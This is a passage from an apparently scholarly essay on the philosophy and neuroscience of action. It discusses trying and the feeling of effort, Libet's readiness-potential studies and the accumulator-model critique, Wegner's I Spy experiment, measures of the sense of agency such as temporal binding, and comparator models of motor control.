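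It is less clear that the reader was trying to do anything when he moved his tongue. The argument from the doubtful onlooker doesn't show that he was, because he had no aim that an onlooker could doubt he would achieve. O'Shaughnessy relies instead on the idea that trying is the expression of a desire to act, and such a desire might be idle and unnoticed. If trying has to serve an intention, the tongue movement involves no trying. Someone who takes that view and still counts the movement as an action can claim only that every intentional action involves trying, not that every action does.

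Ruben holds that anyone who tries to do something believes that he has tried to do it. The reader had no such belief while his tongue was moving, so Ruben would presumably have to deny that the reader was trying. O'Shaughnessy held that people are related to their bodily tryings much as they are to their sensations. He can still allow that a trying may go unnoticed, because people also fail to notice sensations, as Block's example of the drill suggests.

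The man who scratches his arm during an argument is a better example of unnoticed trying, because we can at least say what he is trying to do.

### Effort and the experience of trying

Many nineteenth-century psychologists believed that people feel the signal going out from the brain to the muscles. James thought there was no such feeling, and that the sense of effort comes from muscles that have already contracted. He relied on David Ferrier's observations. Someone who holds out a finger as if to pull a trigger, but only pretends to pull it, may feel that he is exerting himself. Ferrier noticed that such a person also holds his breath and tightens his chest, and that the feeling disappears if he breathes normally. Likewise, patients trying to close a paralysed fist often clench the healthy one without realising it.

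Shepherd's *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* describes two studies from 1993 that tested people who couldn't tense their muscles in this way. Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with atracurium, a drug that left them fully conscious, and tried to move their limbs. They all reported a strong sense of effort, as if the limb were immensely heavy. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt them straighten slightly. They suspected that some signals from the muscles were still getting through. After they blocked these signals by cutting off the blood supply, the illusions of movement stopped, but the experience of trying remained.

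Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett paralysed four healthy volunteers with a similar drug and asked them to inhale as hard as they could and to bend their thumbs. The volunteers were sure they had tried, but they could not identify any sensation of force or effort in those muscles. One reported feeling only a generalised "I'm trying to move". This feeling is difficult to explain in Ferrier's way, since the breathing muscles weren't contracting either. It may be closer to what James called the "fiat", the consent or resolve that an act shall happen, which he did not think was a sensation from the muscles.

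Shepherd takes these reports as evidence of a distinctive experience of trying, which he describes as that of directing effort towards carrying out an intention. It need not involve any particular amount of effort. Ruben says that trying has no obvious feel, and he quotes a patient who knew what he was trying to do with his fingers but felt no effort. He argues that anyone who thinks people try whenever they act has to agree, because easy actions don't come with a sense of trying. That doesn't follow if, as Shepherd holds, people sometimes feel themselves trying and sometimes try without feeling it.

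### Whether the experience is part of the trying

Shepherd argues that in humans the neural activity underlying the experience of trying is part of the activity that directs the action. If so, the experience is at least part of the trying whenever it occurs. He rejects the alternative that the experience only informs us about something happening elsewhere in the brain, as seeing the sky informs us about the sky without being part of it.

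Shepherd first rules out two rival accounts. The psychologist Daniel Wegner held that people infer that they willed a movement when it matches a thought they had just had. On the comparator account, the feeling of agency depends on a match between predicted and actual sensory feedback. Neither account fits the paralysed volunteers, who felt themselves trying although no movement or feedback matched what they were trying to do. They might have been feeling imagined or anticipated feedback, but Shepherd thinks they would then have reported sensations in the relevant parts of the body, and Lansing and Banzett's volunteers reported very few.

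For more direct evidence, Shepherd turns to two studies in which researchers electrically stimulated patients' brains. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) stimulated the mesial precentral area of thirteen surgical patients. This area includes the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare movements. The patients reported urges to make specific movements. They often said that a part of the body was about to move, not that they were about to move it. When the researchers increased the current, that part moved.

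Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the inferior parietal lobule, which Shepherd places earlier in the process that leads to movement. Their surgical patients reported a desire or "a will to move" a part of the body, without any detail about how it should move. A stronger current made them feel that they had made the movement, but it never produced a real one. Desmurget and Angela Sirigu later concluded that these experiences arise before the brain has put together a motor command.

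Shepherd takes the parietal results to suggest that an experience much like that of trying arises from activity in a brain area positioned to direct movement. He admits that we can't tell from the reports whether the patients felt themselves trying. The results also fit the rival view fairly well. If a patient can feel that she has moved when she hasn't tried to, the current may have acted on a system that only registers tryings. Shepherd could answer that the current set off part of a real trying, which then went no further. The patients' reports aren't enough to settle which interpretation is right.

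The paralysis studies also don't rule out every alternative. A separate system could produce the experience by monitoring the intention itself, without waiting for feedback or predicting it. Shepherd himself says that neuroscientists can't yet distinguish the neural basis of an urge to move from that of preparing or trying to move. His conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is rather coarse.

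Even if Shepherd is right, people can try without feeling it. He claims that when someone has an experience of trying, the activity underlying that experience is part of the trying. It doesn't follow that every trying includes such activity, just as a chimney can be part of one house without every house having one. Shepherd himself says that trying need not be conscious and that the experience doesn't accompany all of his own intentional actions. On a long walk, when his attention is elsewhere, his legs seem to him to move more or less by themselves.

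If a friend who thought the man was exhausted said that he was still trying to reach the top of the hill, that would be true. This counts against the objection someone might make that he has stopped trying to walk at that point and is only carrying on out of habit.

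## Whether conscious decisions start our movements

A man on a long walk may take hundreds of steps without deciding on any of them, but most people would say he consciously decided to set off. In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet took the simplest such decisions he could find and tried to time them against brain activity. His results seemed to imply that the brain starts a movement before the person is conscious of wanting to make it.

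### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who moved whenever they liked. They found a slow negative shift in voltage, now called the readiness potential, that could begin a second or more before the movement. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them.

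Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six students, one of whom supplied little usable data. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock-like dial once every 2.56 seconds. They waited for one full turn, then flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions the researchers also asked the students to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

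The students made forty movements in each series. On average they reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In the main group of series in which they reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, or roughly 350 milliseconds before the urge. In series where they had planned some of the movements, it began more than a second before the movement.

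To check the reports, the researchers gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they had felt them. The students' answers were about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for this would move the urge closer to the movement and widen the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge. The students also tended to report moving about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet thought they might have noticed the command going out to the muscle. They may instead have been bad at timing such things, but an error of that size would not close the gap.

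### From the clock to the conclusion

Haggard and Libet later explained why the order matters. If the intention came first, it could start the brain's preparation, but if it came second, it would have to be a consequence of brain activity and not the cause. The argument that consciousness does not initiate action then runs roughly as follows:

1. When people move spontaneously, the readiness potential begins about 550 milliseconds before the movement.
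2. The brain decides on the movement, or initiates it, when the readiness potential begins.
3. People become conscious of intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before the movement, as they report.
4. A cause cannot come after its effect.
5. So the conscious intention does not initiate the movement.
6. Other actions start in the same way.
7. So consciousness does not initiate action.

Libet himself concluded only that the brain usually initiates spontaneous acts unconsciously. He left open whether people consciously initiate acts they have thought about beforehand. He also thought that the 150 to 200 milliseconds after the urge left time for a conscious "veto". His students said that they had sometimes felt an urge, let it pass and waited for another.

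Those abandoned urges make it unclear what the students were timing. Someone who intends to act has settled on acting, but someone who feels an urge and lets it pass has not. The students preferred the words "wanting" and "urge" when they described the experience, so they may not have been timing their intentions at all.

*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to flex before the potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. That earlier decision surely helps to explain why they moved a wrist and not a foot. Libet could reply that it doesn't explain why they moved it just then. But if only the timing had an unconscious start, his discovery is much smaller.

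The accuracy of the reports is harder to assess, because researchers can check when a pulse on the skin occurred but not when an urge did. *Decoding time from space* (2026), a review of the clock method, relates Libet's interpretation to his earlier theory of sensation. He believed that people become conscious of a stimulus about half a second after it occurs but date the experience back to the time of the stimulus. If people date sensations this way, it isn't obvious how they date urges.

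### A build-up without a decision

The most influential objection is to the assumption that the brain initiates the movement when the readiness potential begins. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, note that participants in Libet's task have to move fairly soon but have no reason to choose one moment over another. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, but in this task there is no evidence to build up. Schurger and colleagues suggest that the brain raises activity in its motor areas close to the threshold for moving, and that random fluctuations then carry it across.

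In their model, the level of activity, x, changes in each short step of time, Δt, by

(I − kx)Δt + random noise.

I is a small constant input representing the weak demand to move at some point. The leak, k, drains activity faster as x gets higher. Without noise, x would rise to I/k and stay there. If that level is a little below the threshold, x will cross the threshold only when noise pushes it far enough. In the model, this crossing represents the decision to move now.

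Each value of x starts from the one before, so x usually changes gradually. Suppose we cut out the three seconds before every crossing, line the pieces up at the crossing and average them. Every piece ends with x at the threshold, because that is how we chose the pieces. Just before that, x must nearly always have been close to the threshold. Two or three seconds earlier, it could have been almost anywhere in its usual range, so the average there is about the usual level. The averaged curve therefore starts flat and rises more and more steeply towards the movement. It looks like a readiness potential when turned upside down, because the voltage is negative.

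If someone measured the water level in a windy harbour and averaged only the readings from just before water spilled over the wall, they would find a similar rise. The average would leave out the many times the water rose in much the same way and then subsided.

Libet had considered a similar model in 1983. He argued that something would still have to trigger a bias in the fluctuations when the averaged potential begins, so the brain would still initiate the act before the urge. The accumulator model needs no such trigger, because the push is present throughout the trial. The curve seems to have a starting point only because the average leaves out every fluctuation that did not end in a movement.

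To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with sixteen people. They chose the values of push, leak and threshold that best reproduced how long participants waited before moving. With the same values, the model closely matched the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96) until 150 milliseconds before the movement. This match is fairly impressive because they had not adjusted the values to fit the brain recordings.

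They also predicted that, if activity is always drifting up and down, a person who has to move without warning should respond faster when activity is already near the threshold. To test this, they interrupted the task with clicks at random times and told participants to press a button as soon as they heard one. In trials with the fastest third of responses, the voltage had already drifted in the negative direction well before the click, and it was significantly more negative than in trials with the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the clicks, because they could not predict them. If they had been about to move anyway, they said "coincidence", and the researchers discarded the trial. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial than early, so a general rise in readiness does not explain the difference.

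Schurger and colleagues put the decision to move at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when their participants reported the urge to move. If they are right, Libet's participants had not yet decided to move half a second before the movement, so they were not late in noticing a decision. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations in brain activity. Their model also doesn't include the urge, so it can't be used to determine whether the urge helps push activity over the threshold for movement or merely accompanies the crossing.

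### Later work on the readiness potential

A build-up of neural activity that precedes every movement may also occur when no movement follows, but researchers cannot detect this by averaging only the recordings made before movements. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues therefore compared trials with and without a movement. Fifteen people looked at pictures of landscapes. In some trials they pressed a key when they wanted the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar delay. The averaged recordings showed a build-up close to a second before the key press, but a computer program trained to tell the two kinds of trial apart could do so reliably only from about 100 milliseconds before the key press.

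This supports the view that the decision comes late, although the reviewers whose comments accompany the study had doubts. With so few participants, the program could have missed a weak early signal. It also seemed to use half a second of data for each output, which makes it hard to say exactly when the useful information appeared.

*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) examines whether the early part of the potential is related to conscious preparation. Participants pressed a key whenever they liked, but if they heard a tone, they had to stop themselves and then say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier experiments with similar interruptions had found a build-up in the potential when people said yes. Gavenas and colleagues found one only when the tone came too late for the person to stop. When people managed to stop, the potential was no larger if they said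 they had been preparing. The earlier results may therefore have come from including cases where it was already too late to stop.

It is less clear that random noise is the main cause of the build-up. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues compared people who chose when to skip a tedious wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain recordings varied less from trial to trial as a movement approached, and the drop was larger when people chose the moment themselves. That looks like a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model can reproduce the drop only with the added assumption that noise decreases before the movement. Gavenas and colleagues note that a model in which activity climbs steadily, at a different rate each time, can also explain the shape of the potential and the waiting times.

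Recordings from eight brain areas in mice are further evidence against the noise account. *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, a 2025 preprint, reports that neural activity predicted when the mice would act up to several seconds ahead, and that a deterministic drive was enough to trigger the action, with noise adding some variation. The drive's starting level and rate differed from trial to trial, and its rate increased during each trial. But predicting a decision doesn't show that it has already been made, just as someone who can predict when a bath will overflow, from how full it is and how fast the tap is running, can still turn off the tap.

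*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) describes a paralysed person with an implant in the motor cortex that moved the person's hand by stimulating its muscles. The firing of neurons there largely coincided with the reported onset of the intention to move. This fits a late decision, but the evidence comes from one person, and the firing and the intention could have a common cause.

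Libet's argument therefore depends on a doubtful reading of the readiness potential. This removes his reason for thinking that the conscious urge doesn't start the movement, but it doesn't establish that the urge does.

### Wegner and the I Spy experiment

Daniel Wegner reached a similar conclusion by studying the feeling of having caused something. According to his theory of apparent mental causation, people infer that their thoughts cause their actions rather than perceiving it. They make this inference when a thought comes shortly before an act, fits the act, and no other cause is apparent. If a woman thinks about the kitchen light going out and it does so a second later, she may feel for an instant that she caused it. The feeling should vanish if she sees her son at the switch, and it should not arise if she had been thinking about the radio.

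In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested the first condition. A participant and an accomplice secretly working for the experimenters rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a pointer over a picture of small objects from an *I Spy* book. They were to stop about every half minute, and the participant then rated each stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". Both wore headphones. The participant heard music and occasional words, such as "swan". On some trials, the accomplice heard instructions to stop the pointer on the swan, and the participant heard the word thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

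Ratings for these forced stops averaged about 52 out of 100. They were higher when participants heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Hearing the word shortly before the stop apparently made participants feel more strongly that they had intended it, even though someone else had made it.

Even the higher ratings were only somewhat above the middle of the scale, and with two hands on the board it was hard for anyone to tell who was steering. If the effect is real and quite general, it would still show only that the feeling can be mistaken. A learner driver whose instructor has a second brake pedal may wrongly think that he stopped the car himself, but it doesn't follow that his own pedal never works. To show that conscious intentions don't cause our movements, Wegner would need cases in which people act on an intention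 and would have made the same movement without it. The forced stops aren't such cases, because the participant didn't stop the board at all.

Wegner could reply that the feeling is our main reason for believing that conscious thoughts cause actions, so if it comes from inference, we should stop relying on it. That is reasonable, but an inference can be right, and losing one reason to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions doesn't give us a reason to deny it. Wegner needed other evidence to support that denial, and *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020) describes him as drawing it from Libet.

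### If the start is unconscious

Even if every movement begins before the person is conscious of intending it, Libet's students still flexed their wrists. Their movements differed from a twitch caused by an electric shock because the students understood the instructions, waited for the spot to go round and could often hold back if they changed their minds. None of this depends on whether a conscious urge came first. Three of the five students whose urges Libet timed said a few of their movements had surprised them because they had noticed no urge beforehand. Libet still counted those movements as voluntary acts.

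The causal theory of action supports this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders hold that an agent initiates an action when the agent's own mental states cause it, and an unconscious intention could be such a cause. On this theory, our status as agents would be threatened if we discovered that no intention, conscious or unconscious, causes what we do. Neither Libet nor Wegner found this. Libet's students moved because they had agreed to, and Wegner's participants were only wrong about who had stopped a pointer.

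Some definitions give a different result. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* (2019), a review of brain-imaging studies, describes intentional actions as ones caused by conscious intentionality. On that definition, if all our movements start unconsciously, nobody has ever done anything intentionally. It would be more sensible to give up the definition than to accept that conclusion. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) cites an alternative on which an action is volitional if the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous or innovative, nothing outside the agent immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. A student's flex could meet all these conditions even if it began unconsciously, because someone can be conscious of an action without having consciously started it.

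If Libet is right, anyone who thinks that an action must begin with a conscious act of will that sets the body moving has to conclude that we do not act. Ginet requires an experience in every action, but he can avoid this conclusion because he does not think volitions come before the exertion. Someone who holds only that an agent must be a conscious being could accept everything Libet and Wegner claimed, since their participants were awake and watching a clock or a pointer throughout.

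## What the sense of agency is and how it is measured

Wegner asked people to what extent they had intended a pointer to stop. Other psychologists ask how much control people felt over a tone, a patch of colour or a moving hand on a screen, and most would say that all these questions are about the sense of agency. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, quoted in *Sense of agency for movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018), defines it as "the feeling of making something happen". A single action without this feeling would refute the claim that every action requires it. But to recognise such an action, we would need a way to tell that the feeling was absent.

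### Ownership, effort and judgement

When a nurse lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels his own arm going up but does not feel that he is raising it. Philosophers, following Shaun Gallagher, say that he has a sense of ownership without a sense of agency. The reverse also seems possible, because people can feel that they are steering a cursor without feeling that it is part of their body.

The feeling of effort also differs from the sense of agency. Someone pushing a stalled car that won't budge feels great effort but very little control, while someone turning a page feels hardly any effort. The experience of trying that paralysed volunteers reported is closer to a sense of agency, but a person could presumably feel that she was trying without feeling that she was producing anything.

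The woman who found herself on the next page of her novel made a judgement of agency when she concluded that she had turned the page. Pryke, Jayachandran and Martin (2025), in *The causal neural substrates underpinning prospective and retrospective sense of agency*, describe the feeling of agency as a precondition of the judgement. That looks too strong, since she could reach this conclusion without having felt her hand move.

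### Movements, effects and decisions

Christensen and Grünbaum complain that researchers' definitions of the sense of agency shift between the feeling of moving one's body and the feeling of controlling events outside it. If a visitor presses the button of a broken doorbell, she has no sense of having rung the bell but may still feel herself pressing the button. Pressing it is still an action, so a requirement that every action come with a sense of agency is plausible only if it refers to the feeling of moving one's body.

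Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes broadening the concept to include agency over decisions, the experience of originating and committing oneself to a decision or an intention. Someone could have this experience when deciding to stay silent, even though no movement follows. Kong treats deciding as a mental action in its own right and says that researchers have rarely tried to measure the experience of deciding separately. Kong proposes this as something to study, and doesn't establish that deciding has a feeling of its own beyond knowing what one has decided.

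### Searle and Pacherie on what the experience contains

John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), called the conscious part of raising an arm the experience of acting. He thought it had a content, as seeing a table does. It presents the arm's going up as caused by the experience itself, and it is accurate only if the experience does cause the arm to go up. Landry's patient, whose arm the doctor held still, had the experience without the movement. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating the brain, they said that he had done it and they had not. Searle took their hands to have moved without any experience of acting.

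Searle thought that people sometimes act intentionally without this experience. He distinguished it from the "intention in action", which drives the movement while it is going on. When people do something intentionally without being conscious of doing it, he said, they have the intention in action but not the experience.

Elisabeth Pacherie, in *The Phenomenology of Action* (2008), divides the experience of acting into parts. A woman pouring tea is aware of her goal, a full cup, and of her means, tilting the pot. She also has a sense of starting to pour and a sense of controlling the stream. If the lid drops off and the tea gushes out, she loses the sense of control but keeps the rest. Pacherie connects these parts with different levels of intention, from a plan made in advance to the detailed guidance of the muscles. She also divides the sense of control by level, so a person can feel that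 she is sticking to her plan while feeling clumsy.

Whether the walker is a counterexample to the claim that acting requires a sense of agency depends on which of Pacherie's parts the claim covers. A man on a long walk whose legs seem to move by themselves may still know where he is going and how, so he has the first two parts, awareness of a goal and of a means. If those are enough, he is not a counterexample. But someone can be aware of a goal and a means without feeling that he is making anything happen, so the requirement would then be closer to Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing.

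### Whether there is a feeling to measure

Christensen and Grünbaum think there is some distinctive experience of moving. They say that if you rest your hand on a table and lift your index finger, you experience yourself moving it, though how clearly may depend on how much attention you pay. They also cite studies in which electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain produced urges or sensations of movement. Neither the example nor the studies show that people have this experience when they turn a page without thinking about it.

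In 2015, Thor Grünbaum argued that experimenters tend to assume that the control of movement produces a feeling of agency. They use this hypothesis to explain their results, but he argued that they had not shown the results to be any more likely if it is true than if the control of movement is largely unconscious and feels like nothing in particular, which is a simpler hypothesis.

Grünbaum and Christensen extend the criticism in *Measures of agency* (2020). "Sense of agency" may refer to the ability to tell whether oneself or something else produced an event, or to the feeling of being in control. A person could have the ability without the feeling, because the brain can distinguish self-produced movements from others without awareness. An experiment that tests the ability may therefore reveal nothing about the feeling.

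The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. In a study by Sato and Yasuda (2005), participants learned that one button produced a high tone and another a low one. Later, they sometimes heard the wrong tone or heard the tone up to 600 milliseconds late. They rated the statement "I was the one who produced the tone" from 0 to 100. Grünbaum and Christensen point out that this statement is ambiguous. A rating of 80 may mean that someone had a fairly strong feeling of agency or that they were fairly confident about what caused the tone.

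They also compare these ratings with ratings of weight. If someone says one box feels heavier than another, researchers can weigh both. They have no such check on how strongly a person feels in control, so they can't tell whether a rating of 60 means the same for two people. Nor can they correct a participant who has misunderstood the task, and "sense of agency" isn't an everyday phrase.

Wenke and colleagues (2010) flashed a prime that favoured either a left or a right key, too briefly for most participants to notice. Participants then pressed one of the keys, saw a coloured circle and rated their control over its colour. They rated their control at about 50 out of 100 when they pressed the key that the prime favoured, and about 48 otherwise. Wenke's group explained the difference by the ease of choosing the key. But it is unclear what the participants were rating, because ratings so near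 the middle might mean "I don't know", and an easier choice may simply have felt pleasant.

This is a good argument against treating small differences in ratings as differences in a feeling. It doesn't show that there is no feeling, and Grünbaum and Christensen don't claim it does. They advise studying the ability.

### Attribution tasks and sensory attenuation

Attribution tasks measure how well people can distinguish what they did from what something else caused. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had people draw lines while watching a version of the line that a computer had sometimes bent. Such experiments typically measure how accurately people detect the mismatch. Christensen and Grünbaum used a mechanical device that could extend a participant's finger. The participant said whether she or the device had moved it, and a muscle recording showed whether she was right. Unlike rating scales,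 these tasks have correct answers, but a correct answer may come from a feeling of having moved or from some other clue, such as a slight difference in timing.

Sensory attenuation can be measured without asking people about agency. People find their own touch less ticklish than someone else's, and a tone they produce themselves may seem quieter than the same tone from a machine. A common explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations a movement will cause and weakens them. Researchers have treated this weakening as a sign of the sense of agency, but Grünbaum and Christensen cite evidence that it depends on how predictable an event is, regardless of who produces it.

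### Temporal binding

The most widely used indirect measure comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people watched a clock like Libet's and reported where the clock hand was when an event occurred. In some blocks of trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked. In others, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made their hand twitch. For comparison, a pulse over another part of the head produced a click and no movement. Each event occurred alone in some blocks, and in others a tone followed it after 250 milliseconds. Participants timed only one event per block, either the tone or whatever came before it.

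Haggard and colleagues then calculated how far the judged time of each event shifted when the two occurred together. The perceived interval is 250 milliseconds plus the shift in the tone minus the shift in the first event, where later shifts are positive. This gives 250 − 46 − 15 = 189 milliseconds for the voluntary key press and 250 + 31 + 27 = 308 milliseconds for the twitch.

| First event | Shift in first event | Shift in tone | Perceived interval |
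|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Twitch from magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

The voluntary press and its tone seemed closer together in time than they were, while the twitch and its tone seemed farther apart. Haggard and colleagues called the first effect intentional binding. They proposed that a specific brain mechanism binds intentional actions to their effects and so helps produce the experience of agency.

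The evidence that the interval seems longer after a twitch is weaker than the evidence that it seems shorter after a key press. When the twitch occurred alone, people judged it 83 milliseconds too late, and the shifts correct for this. Without this correction, people judged that the tone came 198 milliseconds after the key press and 240 after the twitch, so neither interval seemed longer than it was. The correction is reasonable, but the interval after the twitch seems stretched only when it is applied. The young adults in *Intentional binding effect in children* showed binding of about 75 milliseconds for both the voluntary action and its tone, and no reliable shift in either direction when the action was involuntary.

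A second experiment by Haggard and colleagues suggested that intention isn't the only thing that affects when people perceive the tone. Twelve students pressed a key voluntarily in every trial. When the tone always followed after 250 milliseconds, they judged it to come 97 milliseconds earlier than it did. When the delay varied unpredictably from trial to trial, they judged the tones that followed after 250 milliseconds to be only 32 milliseconds early, although their key presses were just as intentional.

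### Intention or causation

Other researchers have found binding when nobody acts, or when someone else does. Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, list studies that found it when people watched another person press a button, when an experimenter pushed down the participant's finger, and when a machine pressed the button. One explanation is that people expect causes and effects to be close together in time, and this expectation affects how they perceive the interval. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) similarly proposes that the brain perceives two signals as closer together in space and time if it infers that they have a common cause, which doesn't require an intention.

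The experiment behind that post, reported in *Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), is the best-known test of the idea. People in virtual reality pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself, then estimated how long a tone took to follow. Binding was the same size whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, but in a follow-up, people reported more agency when they had pressed it themselves. If these results hold, binding can stay the same while reported agency changes, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses binding to measure agency.

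Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, disagree. They noticed the estimates in Suzuki's data drifted towards the average interval, as people's estimates tend to when short and long intervals are mixed, and thought this might have hidden a real difference. So they presented each interval in its own block to 26 people. The average estimate was 271 milliseconds when people pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. The true intervals averaged about 467 milliseconds, so people underestimated them in every condition, but most when they acted.

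Wiesing and Zimmermann expected the difference to shrink when they mixed the intervals again, but binding was still stronger for people's own presses. They also failed to reproduce the original result in a direct replication. These findings strengthen the case that acting makes a difference, but cast some doubt on their explanation of Suzuki's result. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* also supports a role for intention. The judged time of the action shifted significantly for voluntary movements, unlike those produced by a current through the muscle.

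Even so, a stronger effect for voluntary actions doesn't show that binding measures a feeling. Hoerl and colleagues argue that helping to bring something about can strengthen a person's belief that one event caused the other. A woman who presses a button at moments of her own choosing, and hears a tone each time, has better evidence that the button causes the tone than someone who sees the button go down for no apparent reason. If binding reflects causal belief, it should be stronger when she acts, whether or not she feels anything distinctive. They also mention that causal belief and agency may each contribute to binding through a separate mechanism. The results so far fit either view.

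### Measures that do not agree

A draft by Pech, Berry and Cleeremans, *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions on the markers*, compares ratings and binding in one task. Participants chose one of nine words and pressed its key, pressed the key for a word the computer had picked, or watched the computer select a word. A picture and a tone followed. Agency ratings were about 61 out of 100 after a free choice, 30 after an instructed press and 28 after watching. Binding, by contrast, was strongest when the picture always matched the selected word, with an average estimate of 373 milliseconds compared with 407 when the picture was random. It was also stronger when people watched than when they pressed an instructed key.

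Most studies have found little evidence that the measures vary together. Grünbaum and Christensen report that Dewey and Knoblich (2014) found no correlation between sensory attenuation and ratings of agency, or between attenuation and binding. A large study by Schwarz and colleagues (2019) found no correlation between implicit and explicit measures. Imaizumi and Tanno (2019) found a correlation between binding and ratings, but they combined trials with different delays. If both measures change as the delay gets longer, they will correlate across all trials even if they are unrelated at any given delay. The two components of binding may also be independent, since Pryke and colleagues cite a study in which shifts in the perceived time of the action were unrelated to shifts in the perceived time of the tone.

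The way psychologists design experiments can partly explain the missing correlations. They try to produce the same effect in nearly everyone, and a measure that differs little between people can't correlate strongly with anything. Grünbaum and Christensen accept that the missing correlations are weak evidence without better comparisons between individual trials.

Researchers who prefer binding also reply that the basic sense of agency is only a "background buzz of control", too faint for people to report accurately, so ratings are bound to miss it. That may be true, but it makes binding very hard to validate. We trust a thermometer partly because it agrees with what we can feel. If people can't reliably report the sense of agency, defenders of binding need some other reason to think that a shorter perceived interval indicates it, and the causal explanation of binding predicts much the same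 intervals.

### Looking for an action without the feeling

In most of these experiments, a low rating concerns the tone, the picture or the colour. A participant who denies that she produced the tone has still pressed the key, and as Grünbaum and Christensen note, we should expect her to feel that she moved her hand. In Pech's study, people gave almost as low ratings when they followed instructions as when they only watched. They were acting when they followed instructions, but they were asked, among other things, how much control they felt over the selection, which the computer had made. Someone who fills in a form at a clerk's dictation might also report little control over what he wrote, without doubting that he was writing.

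A counterexample to the claim that every act requires a sense of agency would need independent evidence that a person did something and evidence that she had no experience of doing it. Weak binding doesn't show that the experience was absent, because an unpredictable delay also weakens binding. The mechanical finger device comes closer to providing a counterexample. If a woman moved her finger voluntarily but sincerely said that the machine had moved it, she would have acted without judging that she had. But she might have faintly felt the movement as her own and then misjudged it.

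Confirming the requirement would be no easier. Even if everyone in an experiment reported feeling in control of their finger whenever they moved it, being asked might have produced the feeling, as it might for the person slicing meat in Audi's example.

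## How comparator models explain the sense of agency

If we knew how the brain produces the sense of agency, we might be able to tell which actions lack it without asking the agent. According to the best-known theory, the comparator model, the feeling arises when predicted feedback matches actual feedback. The model grew out of Christopher Frith's work on schizophrenia in 1992.

### From the goal to the comparison

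Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, use the example of picking up a cup. In their version of the model, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A woman has the goal of lifting the cup, and her brain represents the state her hand has to reach.
2. An inverse model, which works back from a wanted result to the commands that should produce it, sets the motor commands.
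3. The commands go to the muscles, and a copy of them, the efference copy, goes to a forward model.
4. The forward model uses the copy to predict where the hand will go and how the movement will feel and look.
5. The hand moves, and feedback arrives from the skin, muscles and eyes.
6. The brain compares the feedback with the prediction.

The prediction is useful because feedback takes time to arrive, and by then the hand may already have knocked the cup over.

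Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel (2008), in *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand*, found evidence for forward models in a patient, JD, who had lost much of her sense of where her hand was. Without seeing her hand, she could reach to a landmark and from there reach accurately to a target. If a passive movement had brought her hand to the landmark, her reach to the target was very inaccurate. The most likely explanation is that she kept track of her hand using her motor commands, which passive movements don't involve.

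The brain makes other comparisons too. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* describes a system that makes three comparisons, at different times and for different purposes.

| What the brain compares | When | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state and estimated current state | Before the command | Working out the command |
| Desired state and predicted state | Before feedback arrives | Correcting the command early |
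| Predicted feedback and actual feedback | Once the movement is under way | Separating self-caused sensations from others |

Comparisons with the desired state keep the movement on course. Recent versions of the model attribute the sense of agency to the comparison between predicted and actual feedback, although *The Brain in (Willed) Action* notes that the brain can also use this comparison to correct a movement quickly.

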